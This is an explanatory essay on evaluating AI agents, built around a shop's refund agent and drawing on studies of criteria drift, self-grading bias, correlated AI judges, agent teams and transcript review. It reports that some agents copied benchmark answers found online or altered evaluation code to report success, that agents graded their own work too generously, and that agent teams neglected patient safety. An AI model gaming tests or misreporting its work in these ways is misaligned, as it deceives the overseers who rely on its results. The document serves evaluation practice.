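The researchers watched nine practitioners use EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria and builds automatic checks to match a person's grades. The practitioners had up to 40 minutes to evaluate a language model that picked out well-known people and organisations from 100 tweets. Five wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two had required every item the model extracted to be a proper noun, but after seeing the results, they wanted to require only that most were.

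One participant thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first. Another twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, just to be consistent with earlier grades. The researchers doubt that more time would have settled the criteria, because the changes depended on which outputs people saw. But the study was small, and all the participants were developers who used one tool for less than an hour.

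hamel.dev, which Shankar co-wrote, draws a practical conclusion: review some examples before writing detailed criteria. In its example, a support agent correctly follows a policy of passing refunds to a human, and only someone who reads the conversations notices how frustrating customers find it. No list written in advance would have been likely to include that.

Later studies confirm that criteria change, but not that the later versions are always better. Szymanski and colleagues asked participants to write criteria, then showed them three AI answers and let them revise their criteria or add new ones. One dietitian improved the criteria by ruling out two diets that an answer had recommended. But participants also wrote criteria around features that the answers happened to have, such as bulleted lists. Among the dietitians, new criteria about understandable wording rose from none to an average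 of 4.2, while those about follow-up questions fell from 2.6 to 0.6. The answers seem to have drawn the dietitians' attention away from follow-up questions, which they had considered important. The researchers recommend involving experts before they see any output and, if possible, again afterwards.

The amount of drift also varies. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), teaching experts used a chatbot after writing criteria for it, and the criteria needed no major structural changes.

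In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The weight people gave to qualities such as originality and feasibility stayed stable, but their individual scores were only moderately consistent. A person's score out of ten had to move by more than 4.4 points before the change clearly exceeded measurement noise. A system tuned to the first set of ratings seemed to produce better ideas the second time, but the gain disappeared once the team corrected for the change in scoring. Rating research ideas is more subjective than checking a refund, but a builder who tunes an agent to one round of opinions also risks mistaking a change in scoring for an improvement.

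A team can allow for drift by keeping the first list and recording every change to it. The refunds manager freezes the list before anyone sees the agent's results. Anyone, including the engineers, may then propose a change, but someone other than the builder must approve it. Arize, a company that sells evaluation software, recommends giving each criterion an owner, examples of good and bad behaviour, and a record of why it changed. Software can enforce the freeze. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes a system called RULERS that stores criteria in numbered versions nobody can alter.

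The log should distinguish new criteria from loosened ones. A new rule that the agent must say when the money will arrive makes the test harder, so the engineers gain nothing by proposing it. Changing "all" to "most", as the two practitioners did, makes the test easier, which an engineer facing a deadline has a reason to want. The change may still be right, but the manager should ask what customer need it serves as well as how the agent scored.

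Grading the same attempts under both versions of the criteria shows how much a revision changes the score. If an early agent passes 48 of the 60 visible tasks under the frozen list and 52 under the revised one, the four extra passes come from the new criteria, not a better agent. Gaps that appear only after release are recorded in the same log.

Drift also matters less for some criteria than for others. hamel.dev generally advises against writing tests before features, but it makes an exception for constraints where success is already clear, such as never mentioning competitors. The shop's rules on how much to pay and whom to pay fit this exception, but the manager should expect to revise the criteria for tone and clarity after reading the first attempts.

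### When authors have to test their own system

A lone developer may have nobody to write the second list. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) presents a program that checks each action an AI agent is about to take, such as deleting a file, and decides whether to allow it, warn about it, block it or send it for review. Yang, an independent researcher, wrote both the program's 170 rules and its 300 test scenarios. Yang calls this "self-refereeing" and takes several precautions against it.

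Four extra rules recognised obviously fake web addresses, such as evil.com, that appeared in some scenarios. Yang leaves those rules out of the version people would use and reports that version's score of 95.0%, rather than the 97.0% reached with them. Yang also froze the rules before writing 630 more scenarios for tools the first set had left out. The code, scenarios and labels are public, and Yang invites others to dispute them.

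Only the second set showed that AgentTrust's component for decoding commands disguised by an attacker worked. Switching the component off did not change the results on the original 300 scenarios, but on the second set it raised the share of dangerous actions that AgentTrust failed to block from 6.4% to 15.7%.

But the second set did not stay unseen, because when a scenario revealed a missing rule, Yang added the rule and kept the scenario in the test. The paper acknowledges that the resulting 96.7% is not a score on unseen cases. A stricter approach would have been to publish the score from before the rules were added and write new scenarios to test them.

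Yang also labelled the 300 scenarios alone. A written four-step procedure makes the labelling easier to check, and the project includes instructions for outsiders to measure their agreement with the labels, but the paper reports no such measurement. If Yang misjudged which actions are dangerous, the rules and the labels could contain the same mistake.

The clearest blind spot is attacks that combine several harmless-looking steps, such as reading a password file, encoding it and sending it to a stranger. Yang anticipated such attacks and gave AgentTrust a component that looks for seven of these sequences, but wrote no scenario that could test it. All 930 scenarios test one action at a time, so switching the component off changed neither score.

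Yang found this gap by switching off each component in turn, which any developer can do without outside help. If the score stays the same, either the component does nothing or the tests never use it. The method cannot reveal a danger for which the developer built no component, so Yang would still need a list of dangers written by someone else.

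## Separating the AI that does the work from the AI that grades it

An AI model can end up in the same position as Yang. A developer at the shop might ask a coding agent to build the refund agent, then write tests for it, and then judge whether it is ready for customers. The coding agent would then be setting the success criteria for its own work and deciding whether the work meets them.

Some tools write tests automatically. Zhou and colleagues built EvalAgent, which takes an agent's source code and its users' requirements, studies records of the agent's runs, and writes the measures, scoring rules and test scenarios. But the code it reads already contains the builder's assumptions. If the shop's code counts the 30 days from the order date, a test based on that code may do the same.

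Separating the AI that does the work from the AI that grades it is much easier than assigning those roles to two people, since it can be as simple as opening a new session. How much it helps depends on what information the grader has access to and how often the two make the same mistakes.

### Tests written with and without sight of the code

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how faulty code affects the tests a model writes afterwards. They tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Meta's Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek's V4-Flash. The tasks came from HumanEval+, MBPP and BigCodeBench, three public collections of Python problems. Each task comes with a written description, a correct program and a set of tests.

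For every task, each model wrote ten programs. The researchers kept only those that ran without crashing but gave at least one wrong answer. They also dropped any program that failed more than half of the collection's own tests, because its fault would be too easy to find. If several programs remained for a task, they chose the one that failed the fewest tests.

The models then wrote tests under two main conditions. In the first, which imitated everyday use of a coding assistant, the faulty program appeared in the conversation as the model's own earlier answer, and the user asked for tests. In the second, the model started a new session and saw only the task description. A test counted as detecting the fault if the faulty program failed it and the correct program passed it.

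Tests from the new sessions detected about 25% of the faults, compared with 14% for tests from the continued conversations. The gap was statistically significant for all five models and ranged from 7.9 percentage points for Llama 3.3 to 17.7 for GPT-4.1-mini. The researchers call the new sessions a "test-driven" workflow, but the faulty programs already existed in both conditions, which differed in whether the model could see those programs.

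Pasting the faulty program into a new session, along with the task description, lowered detection by 13.2 points on average, about as much as continuing the old conversation did. Removing the description lowered detection by only another 1.9 points, so the models seem to have relied mostly on the code once they had it.

Tests written from the description alone probably caught more faults because they more often checked for the correct behaviour. Neither the number of tests nor their coverage explains the gap. Under nearly every condition, the tests ran more than 90% of the program's lines, and in many cases those written from the description alone reached the faulty behaviour less often than the others did.

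*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) describes a function in a Java library that should treat two pieces of text as equal if they contain the same characters, even if the program stores them in different formats. A faulty version treated "abc" in one format as different from "abc" in another. When given the faulty version, a model wrote a test that required the answer "not equal", but when given the corrected version, it wrote one that required "equal". The model had copied the bug into the test, much as the shop's engineer copied the misread refund period.

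Konstantinou and his co-authors had the models summarise the code first, reason step by step, or check and correct their own tests, but none of these closed the gap. With the checking step, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests instead of 4,374 but still detected fewer faults than it did from the description alone. Even deliberately vague descriptions worked better than accurate descriptions with faulty code.

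The experiment used short programming tasks and mostly small, inexpensive models, and the researchers chose faults that were hard to find. The 14% and 25% are therefore poor guides to how many faults an AI tester would find in a real product, but the comparison between them is more useful. Even the better tests, written in a new session, missed three quarters of the faults. A model that misreads a description while writing code can misread it again while writing tests.

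But a tester who hasn't seen the code may not think of technical faults such as double refunds. A team could have one session read the code and suggest situations to test, then have another session, which sees only the requirements, decide the correct result for each. This approach fits the experiment's results, in which models that saw the code often reached the fault but expected the wrong answer. However, the experiment did not test this combination.

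### Judging work in the conversation that produced it

A model can also be too generous when it grades finished work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to fix problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, taken from SWE-bench, a public collection of real issues in open-source software. A model wrote a patch (a change to the code) and rated, on a ten-point scale, how likely the patch was to be correct. The benchmark's tests then showed whether it worked.

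The researchers used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from broken ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, with ties counting as half. For example, if a judge rates two working patches 9 and 7 and two broken ones 8 and 3, the working patch has the higher rating in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect judge scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

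| How the model met its own patch | AUROC | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| In a fresh context, as part of the user's message | 0.99 | 1% |
| As its own previous turn in the conversation | 0.92 | 8% |
| In the same response in which it wrote the patch | 0.89 | 11% |

The model's ratings of broken patches rose, while its ratings of working ones hardly changed. A team that accepts every patch rated 7 or higher would therefore let more broken patches through.

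The bias appeared when the work was in the model's own part of the conversation. Just telling the model that it had written the work made little difference. Removing the author's name therefore doesn't help if the judge is grading in the same conversation where it wrote the patch.

The bias is also easy to miss when a team checks its judge. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated patches by GPT-5, its AUROC was 0.99 even in the formats that presented the patches as Claude's own. A developer who tested a self-grading system on a stored set of another model's patches could measure 0.99, then get 0.89 once the system was deployed and grading its own patches.

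Khullar and her co-authors used simple prompts and single patches rather than long working sessions, and the size of the effect varied between models and tasks. But the remedy is simply to move the work into a new context and ask for a rating there. This costs somewhat more because the model has to process the material again.

### A planner, a generator and an evaluator

*Harness design for long-running application development* (March 2026), by an engineer at Anthropic, reports a similar problem on larger jobs. Agents that evaluated their own work tended to praise it confidently, even when a person could see it was mediocre. The engineer found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make an agent critical of its own work, and so split the work of building an application among three agents.

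A planner turned a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification. A generator wrote the software in stages, one feature at a time. An evaluator then opened the running application in a browser, clicked through it as a user would, and checked the database. It scored the work on a set of criteria, and if any score fell below its minimum, the stage failed and the generator received a list of faults to fix.

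The specification was deliberately general, so the generator and the evaluator had to agree on what "done" meant before each stage. The generator proposed what it would build and how to verify it. The evaluator reviewed the proposal, and the two exchanged files until they agreed. They settled on 27 criteria for one stage, the level editor of a program for making video games.

The engineer gave the same one-sentence request for the game maker to a single agent and to the three-agent system, using Claude Opus 4.5 for both. The single agent produced an application that looked reasonable, but the game did not respond to the controls. The three-agent version was playable, although the engineer got stuck behind a wall too high to jump. The three-agent system cost more than 20 times as much. According to a summary by Nextpoint, the single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the three-agent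 system took six hours and cost $200.

This comparison can't show how much the evaluator contributed, because the planner had also expanded the request into 16 features and the larger system had far more time to work. The engineer also compared only one pair of applications and judged them personally. The evaluator's logs are better evidence because they record specific faults that the generator had left in its work.

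The separation was also incomplete. The generator wrote the first draft of the success criteria, and both agents used the same specification and model. The evaluator could reject a weak proposal, but it had no user or subject expert to tell it what was missing. In both versions of the game maker, users had to create characters and scenery before they could fill a level, but nothing on the screen indicated this. The engineer discovered the problem by using the product and attributed it to the model's poor understanding of how people use software. An evaluator can check all 27 criteria thoroughly and still miss a problem that neither agent included in them.

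The shop could keep the three agents but have the refunds manager and the support worker write the criteria. The generator could ask questions about the criteria or propose additions. The evaluator would then test the refund agent against criteria that its builder had not drafted.

Even a separate evaluator was lenient at first. In early runs, it found real problems but judged them minor and approved the work. It also tested the obvious features and missed faults in less common ones. Much of its later strictness came from the engineer, who read its logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong, and rewrote its instructions over several rounds. Some faults still got through.

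When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the engineer removed parts of the system to see which were still useful. The new model could build for more than two hours without dividing the work into stages, so the evaluator now checked the application only after the generator had finished a full build. The evaluator added cost but little benefit on tasks the generator could already do reliably. On harder tasks, it still found serious gaps. In a music production program that took about four hours and $124 to build, it found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and, in a later round, that the record button didn't capture any sound. But Claude couldn't hear, so the evaluator was little help in judging how the music sounded.

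These results concern Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and Anthropic has since released stronger models, including Claude Opus 5. A stronger generator may no longer need an evaluator for some jobs, but teams may then give it harder jobs that do need one. The engineer recommends re-examining the system whenever a new model arrives. The shop could run 20 typical jobs with the evaluator and 20 without it, then have someone who doesn't know which are which count the remaining faults.

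### Why nine judges can amount to two votes

One way to compensate for an unreliable AI judge is to take a majority vote among several. The extra votes help less the more often the judges are wrong about the same cases.

Suppose each judge scores 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct verdict, these scores have variance σ², and every pair of judges has an error correlation of ρ. The variance of the average score for *k* judges is

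(σ²/*k*) × (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ).

For *n* independent judges it would be σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that would provide as much information:

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ).

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven developers. The models read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the most common answer among 100 people as correct. Over 1,000 pairs, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the panel had

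9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18

effective votes. Five judges with the same correlation would have about 1.95 and a hundred would have 2.5. However many judges a team added, the total could never exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

Agreement was therefore weaker evidence than it looked. The nine judges were unanimous on 319 pairs and wrong on 29 of them, or 9.1%. Kohli calculates that they would have been wrong on about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. The panel's overall accuracy was 72.0%, almost the same as the best single judge's 71.8%. On two other sets of language questions, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, but a team would need human labels to know which judge was best.

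Some of these questions are ambiguous, which could make the judges look more alike than they are. But even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges had only 2.67 effective votes. Asking them to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. Kohli did not test code review or the grading of agents, where the correlation may differ.

Choosing judges from different companies helped very little. The average correlation was 0.39 between models from different developers and about 0.44 between models from the same one. The most similar pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60.

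*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same tendency in a much larger comparison of more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%, though even unrelated models would probably exceed that because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But more accurate models also agreed more often on their errors, even after controlling for shared developers.

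This affects scores as well as votes. A judge marks the agent's wrong answer as correct if it would make the same mistake, and may mark a correct answer as wrong if it would have answered incorrectly itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges therefore overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones.

Newer models have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers. On one set of 400 pairs, each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three judges together were worth only about 1.4 independent votes.

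Adding weaker models brought in more independent information. Six leading models had 1.88 effective votes, a measure of how much their errors overlap, and adding five small open-weight models (which anyone can download) raised this to 3.83. But the three leading models together were right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the mixed group of 11. On 300 safety questions, where the leading models were less accurate, the mixed group did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%. Effective votes therefore do not predict which panel will be most accurate.

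Even judges that work in different ways can share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares ordinary AI judges with decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation. Where a decision model called Jev was most confident in a wrong verdict, the ordinary judges gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time. If the errors were independent, they would have done so about 50% of the time. More expensive models from the same companies repeated the errors too.

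Some of that overlap may come from the criteria. On most of the rating tasks, Jev and the ordinary judges gave lower marks than the human raters, possibly because the raters followed unwritten conventions. If so, a clearer criterion would help more than another judge. The study of agents' work described earlier used detailed written criteria, which may partly explain why leading models' errors overlapped much less there, though that study measured overlap differently.

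A panel can still help decide which verdicts people should check. In Kohli's main experiment, the panel's majority verdict was right in 91% of unanimous cases but only 63% of cases where at least one judge disagreed. The shop could send every split verdict to the refunds manager, along with a random sample of the unanimous ones.

### Teams in which no agent checks the whole

A team of AI agents can also miss a problem because each agent attends only to its own part. In *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found on 12 tasks that teams of agents achieved business goals better than single agents, but kept less closely to the ethical standards their developers had trained into them. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) then investigated why.

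In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions called for catching at least 95% of cases and spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge cost $500. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so a program had to treat at least 27 of them to meet the safety goal. Even with no unnecessary treatment, that would cost an average of $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose which goal to miss.

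The researchers compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all using the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases that the programs caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams than for the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only one to five points for two less capable models.

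None of the review arrangements tested consistently brought the teams back to the single agent's level. The researchers gave each programmer a reviewer, had the programmers review each other, and had the manager review everyone. They also told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. They checked whether any agent in a run had tested the complete program on real data, whether any had noticed harm to patients, and whether any had tried to fix it. Teams did each of these less often than single agents. Averaged across the models, the single agent's advantage was 24 points, but it fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for the three behaviours.

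The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a safety specification for the whole system and make one programmer its safety lead, with permission to change any file. Appointing a lead without the specification worked well for some models but unevenly for others. The specification seems to have worked differently, by making agents more cautious in their own parts of the program, since it did not lead them to test the complete program more often.

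The explanation fits the sepsis task better than the study's other programming task, a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. There, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, about 3 points, and the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. All the models were Anthropic's. The researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, label the behaviours in the transcripts and told it how each run had turned out. They required quotations as evidence, but the labels could still contain the usual errors of AI judges.

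Suppose the shop uses one agent to read messages, another to issue refunds and a third to write replies, each with its own reviewer. Every reviewer could approve its part while the bank rejects the refund. The shop should make one agent responsible for tracking each refund until it reaches the customer's account. That agent would still be part of the team doing the work, so a separate grader should check the outcome.

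### Which separation to add first

Giving the grader a fresh context is the easiest improvement and should come first. For every attempt, the shop can start a new grading session and provide the customer's message, the transcript, the payment records and the success criteria. In the patch-rating experiment, a fresh context alone raised the AUROC from 0.89 or 0.92 to 0.99.

The next step is to hide the code from whoever writes the tests. For a refund agent, this includes the agent's written instructions, because they may contain the misread 30-day rule. The grader should also not see the builder's explanation of why the result is right, but it still needs full access to the evidence, including the payment provider's records. Anthropic's evaluator similarly judged an application by using it.

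Using a different model comes third, because it takes more work to set up and the benefit is less certain. In the patch-rating experiment, a fresh context gave an AUROC of 0.99, and a different model did no better. Another model is more likely to help where the builder's model lacks some knowledge or often misreads a certain kind of request. The shop can find out whether it helps by measuring how much the two models' judgments overlap on known failures, as it would for two human reviewers. A cheaper or older model may add more than a second leading one, if it is accurate enough.

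Calibration against human labels costs the most, but it is the only way to tell whether the other steps have worked. Kim and colleagues recommend it for each combination of judge and model, because a judge's errors depend on which model's work it is grading. The attempts used for calibration should come from the agent the shop will use, in the same format the judge will see once deployed.

Suppose the refunds manager labels 150 attempts without seeing the AI judge's verdicts, and finds 100 good and 50 bad. At 11 minutes each, this takes about 27.5 hours and costs $2,750. The judge passes 98 of the good attempts (98%) and 20 of the bad ones (40%). It then passes 432 of 500 new attempts, or 86.4%. If *p* is the true share of good attempts, then

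0.98*p* + 0.40(1 − *p*) = 0.864,

which gives *p* = 0.464 / 0.58 = 0.80. The judge's 86.4% corresponds to a true success rate of about 80%, so an agent that seemed close to the shop's 90% threshold is well short of it.

The 40% is based on only 50 bad attempts, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 54%. That uncertainty alone means the true success rate could be anywhere from about 74% to 83%. The correction also assumes that the new failures resemble the labelled ones. If a new version of the agent starts sending gift refunds to the wrong person, and the judge misses that mistake every time, the old 40% no longer applies. The manager should therefore label a new sample whenever the shop changes the agent, the judge or the criteria.

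## Checking the criteria against recorded runs and real use

The refunds manager can label a sample of attempts to check whether the AI judge applies the shop's criteria correctly. Because the manager works from the same criteria, this doesn't test whether the criteria are right. Someone has to check that by reading what the agent did and comparing it with what happened to customers. Anthropic doesn't take a test score at face value until someone has looked into the test's details and read some transcripts.

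### Reading passes as well as failures

Engineers have a reason to read failed runs, since they want to fix them. But a gap in the criteria usually lets a bad run pass, as with the refund to the wrong person, and nobody reads the transcripts of runs that pass.

The shop can draw one random sample from the attempts that passed and another from those that failed. Once the agent is in service, the shop can add a third from real conversations. The support worker reads the samples without seeing the grader's verdicts, notes anything that would trouble a customer, and decides whether each attempt should pass. hamel.dev advises reviewers to focus at first on the earliest mistake in a transcript, because it often causes the later ones, and to wait to investigate causes until the team has decided which problems to fix.

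The support worker then compares these verdicts with the grader's. If the verdicts differ, the refunds manager decides whether the fault lies with the agent, the grader or the criteria.

The reader also checks each of the agent's statements against a record that the agent did not write.

| Agent's statement | Record to check | Possible discovery |
|---|---|---|
| "I've refunded $35 to your card" | The payment provider's records, a week later | The bank rejected the refund |
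| "Your 30 days have passed" | The courier's delivery record | The agent counted from the order date |
| "I've passed this to a colleague" | The staff queue | No request arrived |
| "Our policy doesn't allow that" | The written policy | The policy does allow it |

### How many passes to read

Suppose a share *f* of all passes are false. The chance that *n* randomly chosen passes include no false ones is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing at least one is

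1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If 5% of passes are false, a random sample of 59 passing transcripts has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁹) of including at least one false pass. At 11 minutes each, reading them takes just under 11 hours and costs about $1,080.

| Share of passes that are false | Passes to read for a 95% chance of seeing one | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 5 |
| 5% | 59 | 11 |
| 2% | 149 | 27 |
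| 1% | 299 | 55 |

One false pass is enough to reveal a gap, but not to measure how common false passes are. If the support worker found three in 59, the estimated rate would be 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 14%. Finding none would make a rate above 5% unlikely, but would not prove that there are none.

The calculation assumes that the reader recognises every false pass. A reader who spots only 70% of them needs 85 transcripts rather than 59, because the share of passes they would flag falls to 3.5%. A reader who shares the builder's blind spot won't find the gap however many transcripts they read, so the support worker should do the reading.

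It also assumes that false passes are scattered at random, but they often cluster because a badly written condition can make every attempt at one task pass wrongly. If the shop has run each of its 90 tasks several times, 59 randomly chosen passes may include four from one task and none from another. Reading one pass from every task takes 16.5 hours and covers all the conditions.

### Sorting complaints

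The team can learn from complaints about failures it didn't think of, but only if someone checks each complaint against the tests. The support worker can do this by asking whether any existing task would have caught the problem. In these examples, the shop had released the agent with its original tests and a few later additions.

| Complaint | What the test suite contained | Gap | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
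| "You refunded my brother" | No gift returns | Missing situation | Add a task |
| "It all went on my gift card" | A split payment, with any refund under the limit accepted | Wrong pass condition | State what each card should receive |
| "The money never came" | A task whose grader reads only the shop's database | Grader that cannot detect the failure | Read the payment provider's records |
| "You sent $20 instead of $35" | A similar task, which the agent failed before release | Badly set threshold | Require every amount to be right |

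Sometimes the agent passes a suitable task, yet the complaint is genuine. The agent may be inconsistent, in which case the shop should run the task more times. Or the live system may differ from the one the engineers tested.

After writing a new task, the shop should run the current agent on it before fixing anything. If the agent passes, the task has probably not reproduced the complaint. Once the agent fails for the right reason, the engineers can fix the agent, and the tester from the other team can add a variation of the task to the hidden set. Anthropic recommends prioritizing the failures that affect users most.

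Once the suite changes, new scores can't be compared with old ones, so the shop should also run the previous version of the agent on the new tasks. Reading transcripts also causes criteria drift, so the manager must approve any revised criterion, as before.

hamel.dev suggests reviewing at least 100 new transcripts in each cycle, typically every two to four weeks, and 10 to 20 a week in between. At 11 minutes each, 100 transcripts take about 18 hours. The guide calls for a review after any incident or surge in complaints, and for some randomly chosen transcripts in every batch, because a search for known problems favours the kinds of failure the team can already recognise.

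### What researchers found in agents' logs

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue for reading transcripts in detail. Their "log" includes the transcript, everything the agent received before it started, and the grader's decision. They read hundreds of logs from public test suites, grouped the problems they saw, and compared them with problems that AI safety organisations had reported.

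A score can misstate what an agent can do. Some agents doing web research found the test's own data online and copied the answers, and others changed the evaluation code so that it reported success. Scores can also be too low. In some evaluations, errors in using tools accounted for at least half of the failed tasks.

A score can also be accurate but a poor guide to real use. In one study they cite, the software's maintainers would have rejected half of the solutions that passed SWE-bench's tests. Finally, a score can hide harmful actions. The examples include agents that refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount.

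Kirgis and colleagues then examined the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, using runs by 13 models. They first looked for tasks where fewer than 5% of attempts succeeded or where more capable models did relatively badly. Two AI judges, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, received the instructions, the log and the expected answer, and decided whether each failed attempt deserved to fail. The researchers then checked every task by hand.

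They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the expected answer contradicted the airline's written policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading.

The effect on scores was large. The researchers measured consistency as the chance that an agent succeeds on a task five times out of five. If an agent succeeded in *c* of *n* attempts, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose five successes divided by the number of ways to choose any five attempts:

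C(*c*, 5) / C(*n*, 5).

An agent that succeeds in seven of eight attempts would score 21/56, or 0.375. The average score across the 13 models was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound ones, which implies an average of about 1.6% on the faulty tasks.

The AI judges had instructions to stop if the attempt had passed, so this search could find only good work that the grader had rejected, not bad work it had accepted. Zhu and colleagues had found the second type of error in the same airline tasks, many of which an agent could pass by doing nothing. A team that read only the failures would have concluded that τ-bench was too harsh.

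In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the airline's policy. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the two models had similar consistency scores. For a refund agent, this difference could matter more than the overall score, since customers will soon learn which arguments work.

### Using AI to read the transcripts

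The airline study also tested how much of the reading AI can do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33 tasks, including 24 of the 25 that the researchers judged faulty, so it raised nine false alarms. GPT-5 flagged 35, including 23 of the 25, and raised 12 false alarms. AI judges could reduce the number of tasks that people need to check, but a team that deleted every flagged task would lose many sound ones.

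People don't agree perfectly either. A team at Amazon had separately checked the same tasks by hand and flagged 24. The two teams gave the same verdict on 41 of the 50.

One objection to log analysis is that someone must now check the AI judge that reads the logs. It can also be expensive when transcripts are long, and the money might be better spent on more tests. Kirgis and colleagues reply that recognising one kind of behaviour in a transcript is much easier than doing the agent's job, and that the judge needs to read each transcript only a few times. The airline results support the first point, provided that people check what the judge flags. Several of the study's authors work for organisations that make software for reading transcripts, and the study used one such tool, Docent.

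Even when an agent gets the right result, reading the recorded run helps to judge whether it would succeed again with real customers. An agent that refunds the right amount only because it found the answer in a leftover file will pass the test but fail with customers whose answers aren't in a file. For grading itself, Anthropic sensibly recommends assessing what an agent produces rather than its path, because agents often find valid methods that the test's designers didn't expect.

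### Tests that rejected correct work

CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce the results of published scientific papers from their code and data. Claude Opus 4.5's score on it rose from 42% to 95%. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 post by the benchmark's makers, separates the causes of the increase. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, ran the model in Claude Code, the company's own harness, instead of the benchmark's standard one. That change alone raised the score to 78%. It also cut the cost from $169 to $87, according to the leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*.

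Corrections to the grading accounted for the rest, from 78% to 95%. The makers had run each task three times and accepted answers within a 95% prediction interval, the range in which a further run should usually fall. For three runs with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the standard formula gives about *m* ± 5*s*. If the runs produced 96.1, 96.2 and 96.3, the grader would accept anything from about 95.7 to 96.7. But when all three runs produced exactly the same number, *s* was zero and the range shrank to a single point, so the grader rejected answers that differed only by rounding.

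The makers checked Opus 4.5's answers by hand and accepted them on eight tasks affected by rounding or ambiguous wording. They removed a ninth task because its data had disappeared from the web.

Nobody had noticed these faults when the best agents scored about 20%, because most attempts were correctly marked as failures. As agents improved, grading errors made up a larger share of the remaining failures. A team should therefore read failures again after a large improvement, even if it read them carefully the year before.

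The pass conditions were wrong, and the harness limited what the agent could do. A reviewer could have caught the grading errors at the evidence checkpoint by reversing the planted-faults exercise and submitting correct answers with slightly different rounding. The post doesn't describe a similar search for wrong answers that had passed, so the 95% figure may be slightly too high.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, found a simpler contradiction in its own tasks. According to Anthropic, the agent's instructions in several tasks were to reach a stated score, but the grader required a higher one. Models that followed the instructions failed and could do worse than models that ignored the stated goal. The pass condition was wrong here too, and a reference solution that reached exactly the stated score would have exposed the error at the evidence checkpoint.

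METR uses a suite of tasks to estimate the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a human expert needs. In January 2026, it removed 15 of the suite's 170 tasks, changed 53 and added 73 (METR, 2026). It generally removed or changed tasks because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring was wrong, or agents could easily score well without doing the intended work. With the new suite, the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. The added tasks and random variation also affected these figures, so the repairs alone don't explain the changes.

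METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives some idea of how much work careful checking takes. It describes about 1,000 runs per model. AI models, keyword searches and people flag suspicious runs, and several people review each flagged run before METR decides its score. The evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. METR doesn't report the length of task that models complete 99% of the time, partly because a few broken tasks could distort the result. The shop's rule that every amount must be right is just as sensitive to broken tasks, since a single one could block a good agent.

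### Testers' unease about GPT-4o

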